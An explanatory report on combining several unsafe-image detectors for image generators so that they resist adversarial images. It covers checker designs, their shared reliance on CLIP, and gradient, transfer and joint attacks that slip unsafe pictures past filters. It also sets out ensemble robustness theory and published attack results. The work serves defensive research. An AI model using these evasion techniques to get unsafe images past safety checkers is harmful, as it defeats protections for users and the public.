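# Combining different unsafe-image detectors to resist adversarial images from image generators

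## How image output checkers work and how several can be combined

An image output checker is a model that inspects a generated picture and determines whether the service releases or withholds it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, or the image tool in ChatGPT, turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture, and some of those pictures are pornographic, gory or hateful. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *UnsafeBench* that a malicious user trying to get an unsafe picture from the generators of 2023 had a 16 to 51 percent chance of getting one. Developers can also remove unsafe images from the training data or refuse suspicious prompts, but the output checker is the last control before the user sees the picture.

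A checker can make mistakes by accident, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. One defense is to run several detectors on every picture and merge their outputs into one decision. The group is called an ensemble, and each detector is a member. An ensemble is heterogeneous when its members differ in architecture (the design of the network), training data or the internal representation they work from. Designers hope that a change that fools one member will not affect the others.

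### From prompt to release

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a safety document of September 2026, describes checks before and after a picture is generated. The chat model reads the user's request first and can refuse it. If it does not, a monitor examines the prompt and any uploaded pictures. The monitor is a model that takes in both text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the prompt's intent and the content policy. The generator then produces the picture, the monitor examines it, and the user sees it only if the monitor finds no violation.

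For GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI (2025) combined two kinds of checker at this last stage: classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning monitor that covers the whole policy. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists separate cards for a classifier of such material and for a newer image generator, Images 2.6.

Outsiders cannot take these systems apart. Researchers therefore do much of their work on open checkers, whose code and weights anyone can download.

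### What the common checkers are built on

Most open checkers classify an image from its embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from the pixels. Similar images have embeddings that are close together. The most important encoder here is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its caption have nearby embeddings. A program can therefore measure how close an image is to a word such as "nudity", usually with cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, this is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

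The filter that came with Stable Diffusion uses this measure and little else. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its steps from the public code of version 1.4:

- CLIP's image encoder computes the embedding of the finished picture.
- The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 stored embeddings, each of which stands for a sensitive concept and has its own threshold.
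- If the picture also lies close to any of three "special care" concepts, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds.
- If any of the 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

The developers had published the stored embeddings but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running candidate terms through CLIP and looking for matches. All 17 concepts were sexual and the three special ones described children, so the filter did not cover violence.

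A checker of this design inherits the quirks of its encoder. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. These were false alarms, meaning safe images that the checker withholds. The filter blocked none when the prompt named Joe Biden instead. The results differed because CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the unsafe concepts.

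A developer can also train a small network to classify images from their embeddings, instead of comparing the embeddings with stored concepts. LAION, an organization that publishes image datasets, used this method to tag sexual content in its collection of more than five billion images. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), LAION first used a separate image network, EfficientNetV2, then switched to a small network on top of CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP. It collected training images by searching an older dataset for pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords for five categories, from "neutral" to "porn". The detector therefore depends on CLIP both for its embeddings and for the selection of its training images. NVIDIA still offers this detector, which scores each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), according to its *NSFW Classifier* documentation.

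MultiHeaded, a classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), adds five small classification heads to CLIP, one each for sexually explicit, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. It was trained on 800 labeled images, all from image generators, while most other open checkers were trained on real-world images.

Q16 uses CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) started with two sentences, one describing acceptable images and one describing inappropriate images, and converted them to embeddings. They then adjusted the two embeddings, leaving both encoders fixed, until they separated acceptable from inappropriate examples as well as possible. A new image gets the label of whichever embedding it lies closer to. The examples came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which people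 had rated pictures on a moral scale from 1 to 5. Pictures rated below 2.5 were used as inappropriate examples, and those rated above 3.5 as acceptable ones.

The results help explain why so many developers build on CLIP, since labeled unsafe images are scarce and CLIP needs few of them. Q16 exceeded 90 percent accuracy with about 60 training images and reached 96.3 percent with the full training set. ResNet50, a conventional network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, reached only 78 to 85 percent on the same task.

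NudeNet detects only nudity. Its classifier is an Xception network, an image-recognition design that does not involve CLIP, and its developer trained it on roughly 160,000 automatically labeled images.

The newest designs ask a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text, whether an image is safe. Qu and colleagues turned the open model LLaVA into a checker by giving it each image with three differently worded instructions. A small language model then sorted the answers into safe, unsafe or uncertain. If LLaVA refused to answer, they counted the image as unsafe, reasoning that it had triggered the model's own safeguards. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained such models specifically as judges, using images that human experts had labeled with a safety rating, a category and a reason.

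Google's ShieldGemma 2 works on the same principle. The user supplies an image and a written policy, and the model answers whether the image violates the policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) converts this answer into a score which, leaving out two tuning constants, is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For example, probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a score of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The operator chooses the score above which the service blocks the image.

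The more flexible models are slower and more expensive to run than the small classifiers, which is one reason researchers kept using the small ones. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes to classify 1,000 images with GPT-4V, a commercial model of the time.

| Checker | Architecture | Training data of the checker | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Similarity to stored concepts, with thresholds | None of its own; 20 stored text embeddings | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
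| LAION NSFW detector | Small network on the embedding | Web images picked by CLIP similarity to keywords | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| MultiHeaded | Five small heads on the embedding | 800 labeled AI-generated images | CLIP |
| Q16 | Two learned prompt embeddings | Images with moral ratings | CLIP (ViT-L/14 by default in the public code) |
| NudeNet | Xception network, fully supervised | About 160,000 automatically labeled images | No CLIP; Xception's own features |
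| LLaVA as judge | Vision-language model plus a sorter for its answers | General image-text data and instructions | CLIP |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Vision-language model with a Yes/No score | About 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 web images, with labels from Google's Gemini | That of Gemma 3 |

Four of the five conventional classifiers in the table are built on CLIP, and LLaVA also uses CLIP to process images. Three of the classifiers use the same version, CLIP ViT-L/14. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists it as the parent model of the Stable Diffusion filter, and the LAION detector and the version of Q16 that its developers distribute also use it.

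These three checkers have different heads but share one encoder, CLIP, which limits the variety an operator gains by combining them. If an attacker alters an unsafe picture until CLIP gives it exactly the same embedding as a beach photograph, every checker that reads only this embedding must give both pictures the same result, because it receives identical numbers. An exact match is an extreme case. A picture whose embedding is merely close to the beach photograph's may get past one head and not another, since each head weighs the numbers differently.

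Training data can also overlap in ways that are easy to miss. Qu and colleagues note that LLaVA and InstructBLIP, both open vision-language models, were trained on the same set of machine-written instructions.

### Adversarial images and the people who make them

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model misjudges it. Qu and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimization. Take an image x with the correct label y, and a checker with parameters θ. The loss L measures how far the checker's output is from the correct label. The attacker looks for the alteration Δx that makes

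L(θ, x + Δx, y)

as large as possible while the size of the alteration, ‖Δx‖, stays below a limit ε.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, only has meaning for a given measure of distance. Under the common L∞ measure, ε caps the change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. Qu and colleagues used L∞ with ε = 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

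Attackers usually find the alteration with gradients, which show for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the budget. PGD is the stronger test because it can adjust the direction at each step.

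Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that a detector still judges correctly. Qu and colleagues attacked only images the detector had already judged correctly, so a robust accuracy of 0.6 in their results means 40 percent of the attacks succeeded. The figure excludes the detector's mistakes on unattacked images. It also applies only to the attack and budget tested, and a weak attack will overstate any detector's robustness.

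What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows:

- With white-box access, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of their attacks because its gradients were not available.
- With grey-box access, the attacker knows only a part of the target. For checkers on CLIP this is a realistic case, since anyone can download the encoder even where the operator keeps the head secret.
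- Without such knowledge, the attacker can use a surrogate, a model that the attacker holds and attacks in place of the unseen target. If the resulting image also fools the target, the attack has transferred.

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack for it, whereas a static attacker does not. An attacker who has all the weights of one ensemble member is still static if they don't know that the operator runs two others. The natural adaptive method against an ensemble is a joint attack, which optimizes one image against all members at once.

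On a hosted service, the user never handles the picture between generator and checker, a practical difficulty for attackers that experiments tend to leave out. An attacker can introduce an alteration only through the prompt or through an uploaded picture that the generator edits, and the generator may well destroy it. Qu and colleagues altered finished image files directly, which measures how fragile a checker is but gives the attacker more control than a user of such a service would normally have.

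### Three rules for combining checkers

Suppose an operator runs three checkers on one picture: NudeNet, the LAION detector and a vision-language judge. Each gives the picture a score between 0 and 1 and flags it at 0.5 or above. The scores, made up for this example, are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30.

Under the any-flag rule, the service withholds the image if at least one member flags it as unsafe. NudeNet does, so the service withholds it. Under a majority vote, the service withholds the image only if more than half of the members flag it. Only one of the three does, so the user receives it. With an averaged score, the operator compares the mean, (0.90 + 0.45 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.55, with the threshold. The mean is just above the threshold, so the service withholds the image.

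If an attacker lowers NudeNet's score from 0.90 to 0.70 without changing the others, the mean falls to 0.48 and the averaging service releases the image, even though NudeNet still flags it. The any-flag service still withholds it. To get past the any-flag rule, the attacker has to push every detector's score below its threshold with the same image.

This strictness can cause more false alarms. If each of three members wrongly flags 5 percent of safe pictures, and their errors are independent, the any-flag rule withholds 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, of safe pictures, while a majority vote withholds less than 1 percent. If the members all err on the same pictures, both rules withhold 5 percent. Averaging also requires the scores to be on a common scale, because a cosine similarity of 0.3 and a probability of 0.3 mean different things.

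Researchers commonly combine Q16 and NudeNet using the any-flag rule. Schramowski (2023) explains in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Q16 does poorly on explicit nudity because its training images contain hardly any, so NudeNet covers those images. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes the same pair and rule as a way to label generated training images.

Pairing Q16 with NudeNet covers more kinds of unsafe content but does not necessarily add resistance to attack. If Q16 tends to miss nude pictures, an attacker with such a picture has to fool little more than NudeNet. The pair gives a second line of defense only for content that both detectors can recognize. The majority vote that Qu and colleagues took over three instructions to LLaVA reduces the effect of wording, but all three votes come from one model with one image encoder.

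The argument for heterogeneous ensembles is that truly different detectors will resist transferred images, because an alteration that exploits a surrogate model's weaknesses should fail against a model with different weaknesses. The counterargument, familiar from a 2017 study of combined weak defenses, is that a combination fails once an adaptive attacker targets all its members jointly.

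## What theory says an ensemble can and cannot guarantee

The arguments for and against heterogeneous ensembles both depend on overlap, meaning how often an alteration that fools one detector also fools the others. Under the any-flag rule, the mathematics is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The any-flag guarantee

Take one unsafe picture and a perturbation budget. Let E₁ be the set of altered versions within the budget that detector 1 misses, E₂ the set that detector 2 misses, and so on up to detector k. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, use equivalent sets for image classifiers in general. The service releases an altered picture only if every detector misses it, so the attacker has to find one in the intersection

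E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₖ.

This intersection lies inside each of the sets, so if even one set is empty, no alteration within the budget gets the picture released. An any-flag ensemble is therefore at least as robust as its most robust member. This is true for each picture separately, so different detectors may protect different pictures. The result holds however the detectors work, even against an adaptive attacker with full white-box access.

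Other rules lack this guarantee. Suppose an attacker can fool detector A only on the first 50 of 100 unsafe pictures and detector B only on the other 50. The any-flag rule releases none of them. An averaged score could release all 100 if the fooled detector's score drops far enough each time. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that an averaging ensemble can therefore be less robust than its weakest member, although averaging is not inherently more vulnerable. A majority vote of three detectors releases any unsafe picture that fools at least two of them.

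The guarantee covers only attacks that try to get an unsafe picture released. An attacker who wants the service to withhold a safe picture needs to fool only one detector, so an any-flag ensemble is at least as vulnerable to that attack as its weakest member.

The guarantee is also useless when every member is weak. If an attacker can fool each detector separately on every picture, the most robust member has a robust accuracy of zero, so an ensemble "at least as robust as the best member" could also have a robust accuracy of zero. The intersection might still be empty, but the argument gives no reason to expect it. Ordinary image classifiers are about this weak. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues attacked a network that correctly classified 95 percent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set. After 500 steps of PGD, with no pixel value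 changed by more than 8 out of 255, its accuracy was 4 percent. The accuracy of an average of two such networks was 2 percent.

### Correlated errors and the price in false alarms

Against a static attacker, the outcome depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. Suppose three detectors each miss 30 percent of the adversarial images made against a surrogate. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same image in 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, of cases. If they always miss the same images, the figure is 30 percent. It could also be zero, because the three sets of misses add up to only 90 percent of the images and so need not overlap.

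Even a small overlap in the detectors' errors can greatly raise the ensemble's miss rate. If three detectors each miss 30 percent of unsafe images and their errors are independent, they jointly miss 2.7 percent. If they behave identically on a fifth of the images and independently on the rest, they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 8.2 percent, which is about three times as many. An operator therefore has to measure the miss rate of the whole ensemble, because multiplying the detectors' individual rates assumes independence, which is in doubt.

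Formal results on majority votes rest on a similar assumption. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) covers ensembles drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform a task about equally well. If the models are independent, the probability that an attack defeats the vote falls exponentially as the ensemble grows, and a similar bound holds if they are weakly correlated. The vote helps only if each model is wrong less than half the time, and with only a few models the improvement is modest. Three independent detectors that each miss 30 percent of unsafe images would miss 21.6 percent under a majority vote, compared with 2.7 percent under the any-flag rule.

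The assumption that detectors err independently is doubtful when an attacker chooses the images. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) warns that assumptions valid for ordinary inputs no longer apply under attack. An adaptive attacker looks for images on which the detectors err together, so the 2.7 percent figure does not apply to that attacker. Even a static attacker can keep trying. If each image has a 2.7 percent chance of getting through, 100 independent attempts give a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

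The any-flag rule increases false alarms. If three independent detectors each wrongly flag 3 percent of safe pictures, together they withhold 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 percent. On a service that produces a million safe pictures a day, that means about 87,000 withheld pictures instead of 30,000. To bring the total back to 3 percent, the operator would have to set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags only about 1 percent, which would make each detector miss more unsafe pictures. A fair comparison between an ensemble and a single detector should therefore use the same overall false-alarm rate for both.

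Correlation helps the operator here, because a safe picture that several detectors wrongly flag counts as only one false alarm. The best detectors to combine would wrongly flag the same safe pictures but miss different unsafe ones.

### How much a joint attack costs

A linear approximation gives a first estimate of how much more an attacker must alter an image to evade the detectors jointly than to evade a single one.

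Let m be a detector's margin, the amount by which its score for the picture exceeds the threshold, and let g be the gradient of that score. If the attacker adds a small alteration δ, the margin changes to about

m + g·δ.

The detector misses the image once the margin falls below zero. The shortest change that reduces the margin from m to zero points opposite to the gradient g, and its L2 length (the straight-line distance, with each pixel value as one coordinate) is d = m / ‖g‖.

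Now take k detectors with equal margins, whose gradients have equal length and are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another:

- Moving a distance d against the first gradient uses up the first detector's margin. It leaves the other scores unchanged, because the move is at right angles to their gradients.
- The attacker therefore has to move a distance d in each of k perpendicular directions.
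- By Pythagoras' theorem, the total length is √(d² + d² + … + d²) = √k · d.

Three orthogonal detectors multiply the budget an attacker needs by 1.73, and four double it. A tenfold increase would take 100 detectors. Three detectors therefore do not stop an attacker who already has twice the budget needed to defeat one.

In practice gradients are rarely exactly orthogonal. If every pair has the same cosine similarity c, the same calculation gives a length of

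d · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

The table shows the factor by which d grows.

| Cosine similarity of the gradients | 2 detectors | 3 detectors | 10 detectors | Limit for many detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (orthogonal) | 1.41 | 1.73 | 3.16 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Any positive similarity between detectors limits the protection that extra detectors can add. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, an unlimited number of detectors is no harder to fool than two orthogonal ones.

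The attacker must change the image more when the detectors' gradients oppose each other. A cosine of −0.5 between two detectors' gradients doubles the required length. If the gradients cancel, meaning that some sum of them with positive weights equals zero, no small step lowers all the scores at once. The simplest case is two gradients that point in exactly opposite directions. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) rates an ensemble by the fraction of all directions that lower every member's confidence. These directions form a cone, and the ideal ensemble has a rating of zero.

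The detectors' gradients are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with so many dimensions and only a handful of gradients, some direction will almost always lower every score. If the gradients are nearly opposed, though, lowering every score can require a larger change to the image.

The approximation breaks down in several ways:

- **Curvature.** The gradient changes as the picture changes, so the gradients at the starting point become less informative the further the attacker moves. The true joint alteration may be shorter or longer than the estimate.
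- **Unequal detectors.** With orthogonal gradients and single-detector distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, the joint distance is √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²). For distances of 1, 1 and 5 this is 5.2, so adding two weak detectors to a strong one raises the attacker's cost by only 4 percent.
- **The measure of distance.** The factor √k belongs to L2. Suppose one detector reads only the left half of the picture and the other only the right half. Their gradients are orthogonal, but an L∞ budget caps each pixel separately, so the attacker can alter both halves at full strength and the second detector adds no cost.
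- **Uninformative gradients.** A detector that rounds or compresses the picture first may have a gradient close to zero even though a small alteration would fool it.

The increase in distortion that a joint attack needs on real networks can therefore differ a good deal from √k, so it has to be measured.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of the mistakes networks make on adversarial images come from patterns that help predict the label, so separately trained networks may share these mistakes. Training rewards a network for using any such pattern, including faint ones that people do not notice. A pattern can be useful in ordinary pictures but fragile, because a small alteration can erase it or replace it with one typical of another class.

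Their main experiment tested this. They altered training images slightly so that an existing network misclassified them, for example a dog as a cat. They then relabeled each image with the network's incorrect class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labeled test images far better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that correlate with the new class in ordinary images, because the new network had little else to learn from.

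This account explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same fragile patterns, because those patterns improve accuracy for both, so an alteration that manipulates the patterns fools both networks. Training unsafe-image detectors separately therefore offers little protection by itself. Detectors built on the same CLIP encoder necessarily share its fragile patterns. Different encoders trained on similar web pictures may also share many fragile patterns, although how many has to be measured.

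Grefenstette and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They made adversarial images against two surrogate image-recognition networks, a Wide ResNet and one resembling VGG, then tested the images on networks that had played no part in the attack. A single undefended Wide ResNet classified about 26 percent correctly, an average of two 22 percent, and an average of four 24 percent. The averaged networks shared an architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting values, which evidently gave them no useful variety. Adversarial training, in which the developer includes attacked images in the training data, helped far more than adding similar networks. A single network trained this way classified 81 percent of the same images correctly.

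### Certified ensembles

Robust accuracy measured in an experiment can fall when someone invents a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no alteration within a given distance changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof.

Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates. The classifier labels many copies of the picture, with different random noise added to each, and outputs the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gets that label, no alteration with an L2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this limit, called the certified radius, is 0.64. Since p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds with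 high confidence, typically 99.9 percent.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out when combining models extends this radius. Their main theorem concerns a weighted average of the members' scores. For a choice between two classes, with weights wⱼ, margins mⱼ and gradients gⱼ, the ensemble is robust within an L2 radius r if

‖Σ wⱼgⱼ‖ ≤ (1/r) Σ wⱼmⱼ − βr Σ wⱼ.

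The constant β limits how quickly any member's gradient can change between nearby pictures. The same inequality with a plus sign before β is necessary for the ensemble to be robust within r. Both conditions are easier to meet when margins are large and the members' gradients partly cancel when added.

If β is zero, the members are linear and the two conditions coincide. For two linear members with equal margins, equally long gradients and equal weights, the certified radius grows by a factor of √(2 / (1 + c)), as in the derivation above. The gap between the conditions widens as β and r increase, and the theorem does not determine whether an ensemble in that gap is robust.

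For ordinary networks, β is so large that the theorem certifies almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore smoothed the models with noise, which limits β to 2/σ². In practice, they certified the averaged ensemble as a whole by randomized smoothing. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 21.9 percent for a strong single model, 24.2 percent for an average of three models, and 30.3 percent when the ensemble was trained with a method that rewards diverse gradients and large margins.

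On the larger photographs of ImageNet, this training lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 55.2 to 49.8 percent and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 3 from 22.0 to 23.2 percent. An alteration of length 3, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only about 2 steps out of 255.

The members of each of these ensembles shared an architecture. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the analysis to members trained by different methods and explains how mixing them can reduce variance and enlarge the certified radius. It also warns that an ensemble can do worse if the assumptions behind the analysis fail.

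How an operator combines certificates also matters. In a cascade, the system consults the models in a fixed order, and the first one that can certify its answer decides. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's answer is not necessarily certified, although earlier researchers had treated it as such. Suppose the first model cannot certify its answer for a picture, so the second decides and certifies "unsafe". The first model may be able to certify "safe" for a slightly altered version, which flips the cascade's answer even though both certificates are valid.

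The error has large practical effects. One cascade for classifying handwritten digits had a supposed certified accuracy of 96 percent, but its accuracy was 11 percent under Mangal and colleagues' attack. The correction applies to cascades and does not affect the averaged ensembles of Yang and colleagues.

Mangal and colleagues also gave a voting rule that keeps certificates valid. The ensemble certifies its answer only if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any other answer plus all uncertified votes. In their example, three models each have valid certificates for 50 of 100 pictures. Each of the first 75 pictures has certificates from two of the models, so the vote certifies those 75.

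The any-flag rule has a simpler certificate for unsafe pictures. If one member is certified to flag every version of a picture within the radius, the service will withhold every version, whatever the other members do. The rule therefore covers the most pictures when members certify different ones, whereas voting needs their certificates to overlap. If three detectors each certify 33 unsafe pictures, with no picture in common, the any-flag rule covers all 99 and a majority vote covers none. However, every member has to certify a safe picture to guarantee that it will get through.

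### Choosing a detector at random

An operator could also draw one detector at random for each picture, so that the attacker does not know which one to fool. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) analyzed this as a game between a defender who picks a classifier and an attacker who picks the alterations. If neither side randomizes, the game has no equilibrium, because the best attack on any classifier gives the defender a reason to switch to another, which has a different best attack. They also showed that an attack meant to work against any unknown classifier is always less effective than one tailored to a known target, which supports the distinction between transferred and adaptive attacks.

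Pinot and colleagues then proved that a random mixture of two classifiers can beat any single deterministic one in the worst case. The proof assumes two classes and an attacker who does not randomize and is penalized for altering pictures. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, later showed that approximate equilibria always exist if both sides may randomize, a question Pinot and colleagues had left open.

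Later work undermined the experimental support for this idea. Pinot and colleagues had reported 55 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for their mixture, against 42 percent for a single model with adversarial training. Their attack followed the average gradient of the two classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that such an attack may fail to fool either classifier, even where the attacker could easily have fooled one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack works through the members one at a time and keeps a step only if it does not raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. They tested both attacks on a randomized pair of ResNet-20 networks built by Pinot and colleagues' method. The pair's accuracy was 61.1 percent under the older attack and 40.7 percent under the new one. The single adversarially trained model scored 45.7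 percent, so using it alone would have been better.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87 percent of the adversarial images made against another member, but none of those made against itself. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.4 percent under the older attack and 14.9 percent under the new one, so the group could be attacked successfully even though attacks rarely transferred between its members.

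In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag derived exactly when randomization helps. For two classifiers, let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can make each one err. Let P be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same alteration. Choosing at random beats the better classifier only if P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best choice is then an even coin flip, with an error rate of

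(η₁ + η₂ − P) / 2.

If each detector fails on 50 percent of all pictures and P contains 20 percent of all pictures, the coin flip fails 40 percent of the time. If all the pictures are unsafe, the any-flag rule would release at most 30 percent, because the 20 percent in P never get past both detectors.

For larger groups, let ηₖ be the k-th lowest individual error rate. The error rate of a classifier chosen at random cannot fall below the smallest value of ηₖ / k. Three classifiers that each fail on half of the pictures therefore cannot get below 16.7 percent. Dbouk and Shanbhag used the theory to design a new training method and tested it with their stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, five randomly sampled ResNet-20 networks reached 47.4 percent accuracy under the attack, compared with 42.0 percent for one adversarially trained network.

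Later work qualified the claim that randomization is necessary. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) proves that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. This result covers an output checker that decides between "release" and "withhold". With more than two classes, randomization can still matter, according to *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025).

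For an operator who already has several detectors, choosing one at random saves computing power and keeps the false-alarm rate at the members' average. But random choice is never better than the any-flag rule at stopping unsafe pictures, because it can release a picture that only one detector misses. It is also vulnerable to repeated attempts if the service draws a new detector each time. A picture that gets past one of three equally likely detectors then has a one-in-three chance of release per submission, and an 87 percent chance of release at least once in five submissions.

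## Experiments in which the attacker targets every member at once

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) were the first to measure systematically how difficult a joint attack is on real networks. They asked whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one and concluded that they do not. Their study is the main source of scepticism about ensembles.

### The 2017 study

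He and colleagues used two standard sets of small pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They drew 100 test images at random from each set and attacked those that the classifier labeled correctly. Their attacker was adaptive and had white-box access. Instead of fixing a perturbation budget, they had an optimizer search for the smallest successful alteration by minimizing

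‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′).

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. The penalty J falls as the altered picture comes closer to fooling the system, and the constant c balances the two terms. The results are average L2 distortions, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Combining defenses helps if the combination requires much more distortion than its strongest defense alone.

The first defense was feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues had proposed. It runs one classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer color levels, and one smoothed with a median filter. If the class probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold, the system rejects the picture as adversarial. Reducing the color levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two methods should complement each other. Xu and colleagues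 had measured a detection accuracy of 99.74 percent against static attacks.

The adaptive attack succeeded on every MNIST image. The average distortion was 1.38 without a defense, 3.86 with color reduction alone and 4.76 with the combination, so fooling the combination took 23.3 percent more distortion than fooling color reduction, its strongest part. The attack also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, but there fooling the combination took less distortion (0.601) than fooling color reduction alone (0.945).

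The CIFAR-10 result probably reflects an imperfect attack. A picture passes the combined system only if all three versions of it get similar probabilities, so a picture that fools the system will usually fool the color-reduced classifier too. The attack on color reduction alone must therefore have missed some smaller alterations, which can happen because an optimizer doesn't always find the smallest distortion that works.

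He and colleagues call these distortions very small, but that understates the distortion on MNIST. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, a distortion of 4.76 would change each pixel by 0.17, about a sixth of the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.601 spread the same way would change each color value by less than 3 steps out of 255.

The second defense, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines one general classifier with 20 specialists that each cover only some of the ten digits, and it treats a picture as suspect when the classifiers disagree. He et al. chose a random wrong label for each MNIST image and attacked the general classifier together with every specialist that covered that label. The attack made all of these classifiers output the chosen label on every image. The average distortion was 2.50, 81.2 percent more than for a single classifier. The single-classifier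 figure seems to come from attacks that accepted any wrong label, so part of the increase may be due to the harder goal.

The third defense comes closest to an output checker, because it used the any-flag rule. He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently to recognize adversarial images:

- Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish original pictures from adversarial ones.
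- Metzen and colleagues trained a similar network on the classifier's inner layers.
- Feinman and colleagues looked at the classifier's final hidden layer and estimated how common a picture's values there are among ordinary pictures.

To attack all three detectors at once, He and colleagues included the highest of the three detector scores in the attack's objective. When the highest score is below the threshold, the other two are as well. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion rose from 0.11 for the classifier without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which is still less than one step out of 255 per value.

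This ratio of 1.64 is close to √3, or 1.73, the factor for three equally strong detectors with orthogonal gradients. The published figures are rounded, and any ratio from about 1.5 to 1.8 would fit them. The match may be a coincidence, because the √3 estimate compares three detectors with one, whereas He and colleagues compared a classifier and three detectors with the classifier alone. Their attacker had to fool all four models, for which the same estimate gives a factor of 2.

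### What transfer between the three detectors explains

To find out why the combination added so little, He and colleagues attacked each detector separately and tested the resulting images on the other two. The table gives the share of images that fooled each detector.

| Images made against | Fooled Gong | Fooled Metzen | Fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
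| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He et al. argue that the attacker's task is easier because images that fool one detector often fool the others. This is clearly true of Feinman's detector, which added little protection once an attacker had fooled either of the others. Images that fooled Feinman's detector fooled the other two much less often, at rates of 18 and 21 percent.

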